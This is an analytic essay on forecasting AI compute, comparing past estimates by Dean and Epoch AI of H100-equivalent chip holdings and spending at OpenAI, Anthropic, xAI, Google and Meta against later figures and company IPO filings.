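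A forecast that applied capex growth to OpenAI would already be too low by the end of 2026 if OpenAI's computing power more than triples this year, as Epoch expects. Extending OpenAI's own growth rate for much longer would eventually produce an estimate that is too high, because a developer cannot outgrow the world stock indefinitely. In Epoch's example, two developers together hold 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

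It is safer to multiply growth in the world's AI compute by growth in the developer's share of it. In April 2025, Dean did this for the leading AI company, multiplying world growth of 2.25 times a year by share growth of 1.5 times to get 3.4 times. OpenAI's share of all chips sold did grow about 1.5-fold in 2025, but world compute grew faster than Dean expected, so OpenAI's total compute grew 4.5-fold.

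The largest training runs have also grown at a different rate from developers' computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the 2.5-fold yearly growth in leading systems' performance to 1.6-fold growth in both the number of chips and the performance per chip. The largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year over much the same period, partly because they ran for longer. Since early 2025, developers' computing power seems to have grown much faster than the largest known run. A forecaster who assumed that the two grew at the same rate would have underestimated the growth of training runs in the earlier period and overestimated it in the later one.

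Growth rates for the same quantity also depend on the period measured. Epoch AI found that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises the older estimate for chip sales since 2022, which was 3.3-fold a year with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The current 2.5-fold figure is outside that interval but does not contradict it, because the interval described growth over the period Epoch had measured, not future growth.

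### How earlier estimates have held up

The oldest company estimates gave ranges too wide to be badly wrong. Dean quotes Epoch's ranges for the start of 2024, which were 150,000 to 600,000 H100e each for Meta and Microsoft and 400,000 to 1.4 million each for Google and Amazon. Subtracting Dean's estimates of 2024 purchases from Epoch's current figures for the end of 2024 gives about 280,000 for Meta, well inside its range, and about 360,000 for Google, just below its range. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, October 2024) used essentially today's method for Nvidia chips, dividing total sales among customers. However, it compared chips by their 16-bit speed, so its totals are not strictly comparable with today's, which use 8-bit speed.

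Dean's figures for the end of 2024 are more specific. Epoch's later estimates have better evidence behind them, but most are still estimates (H100e):

| | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch's later estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, used | 460,000 | 384,000 | +20% |
| Anthropic, used | 360,000 | 209,000 | +72% |
| xAI, used | 200,000 | 203,000 | −1% |
| Google, owned | 1.8 million | 1.36 million | +31% |
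| Meta, owned | 1.1 million | 0.83 million | +33% |
| World total | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million | +27% |

The match is best for xAI, whose main cluster was public knowledge, and worst for Anthropic. At Epoch's estimated price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, 360,000 H100e would have cost about $6.1 billion a year, while press reports imply that Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of about $3.6 billion. Dean had included a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips from Amazon, much of which may not have been running yet.

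Dean also forecast a world total of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, only 10% below Epoch's later estimate of 20 million. This was partly luck, because the starting point was too high and the forecast growth, 2.1-fold, was too low, so the errors cancelled. These errors probably no longer cancel. Dean expected 40 million by the end of 2026, but if sales have followed their trend, the total passed that level around September.

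The forecasts for individual companies varied more in accuracy. Dean expected Google to add 2.2 million H100e in 2025 and Meta 1.6 million, while Epoch AI's figures imply 3.6 million and 1.5 million. Google's capex was 22% higher than Dean assumed, but cheap TPUs probably made a larger difference. Epoch's performance-per-dollar figure for the TPU v6e implies about $4,400 per H100e for the chip alone, whereas Dean assumed about $20,000 of server spending per H100e. Dean forecast that xAI would add 1.3 million H100e, based on a plan to spend around $30 billion, but Epoch's estimates for xAI rose by only about 0.4 million.

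*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own AI 2027 predictions, reports that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, while quantitative measures overall progressed at about 65% of the predicted rate. The largest training run may have been an exception. The graders' best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, but they described their uncertainty as extremely wide. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is about twice the middle hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5, and the ranges overlap. A forecast of the largest run may therefore stay ungraded long after the forecast date.

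### What the company filings confirmed

Anthropic's IPO filing can be used to check the spending figures that estimators had taken from press reports. Before the filing, Epoch AI used a reported $6.8 billion for Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 and allowed for an error of 20% either way. The later figure of $7.3 billion is 7% higher, which is within that margin. The filing also shows that spending rose steeply during the year. Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half, which leaves about $5 billion for the second. Epoch had assumed that growth was probably faster late in the year.

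Press reports about early 2026 were also close on the level of spending, but less so on growth. They put Anthropic's compute bill at about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, an increase of 100%. The actual figures were about $3.35 billion and $5.6 billion, an increase of 67%. Each reported figure was within about 10% of the actual one, but the first was too low and the second too high, so the reports greatly overstated growth.

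The filing cannot settle how many chips Anthropic was using, so the central estimate for the end of 2025 still rests on OpenAI's memo.

SpaceX's filing was more useful because it gave chip counts for the Colossus sites. It also provided a check on converting between chips and power. With 200,000 Hoppers and 250,000 Blackwells, the two sites would need about 830 megawatts of IT power by Epoch's specifications, or 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. SpaceX reported that their capacity was about 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026.

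SpaceX did not say in the filing exactly when each phase of Colossus 2 started running, so Epoch could not rule out extra chips at the end of 2025. SpaceX also combined cloud rental with other infrastructure costs, so Epoch had to infer how much compute xAI was renting from the rise in the combined costs, about $1.8 billion in 2025. It estimated perhaps 57,000 to 114,000 H100e.

### What the revisions changed

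The biggest revisions Epoch AI has logged were to its estimates for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips, for which it had the least direct evidence. Amazon's own count was just inside Epoch's earlier 90% interval.

On Epoch's current figures, the TPU revision added about 0.7 million H100e to Google's total as of September 2025, and the Trainium revision removed about the same amount from Amazon's. The world total therefore hardly changed, but the estimated gap between the two companies grew by about 1.4 million H100e. Offsetting revisions like these can change a nowcast of Google DeepMind or Anthropic while barely affecting one of the whole world.

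Some apparent revisions only reflect additional data. Epoch AI first published a world total of more than 15 million H100e, and by May 2026 its total was 20 million. Most of the increase came from the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025.
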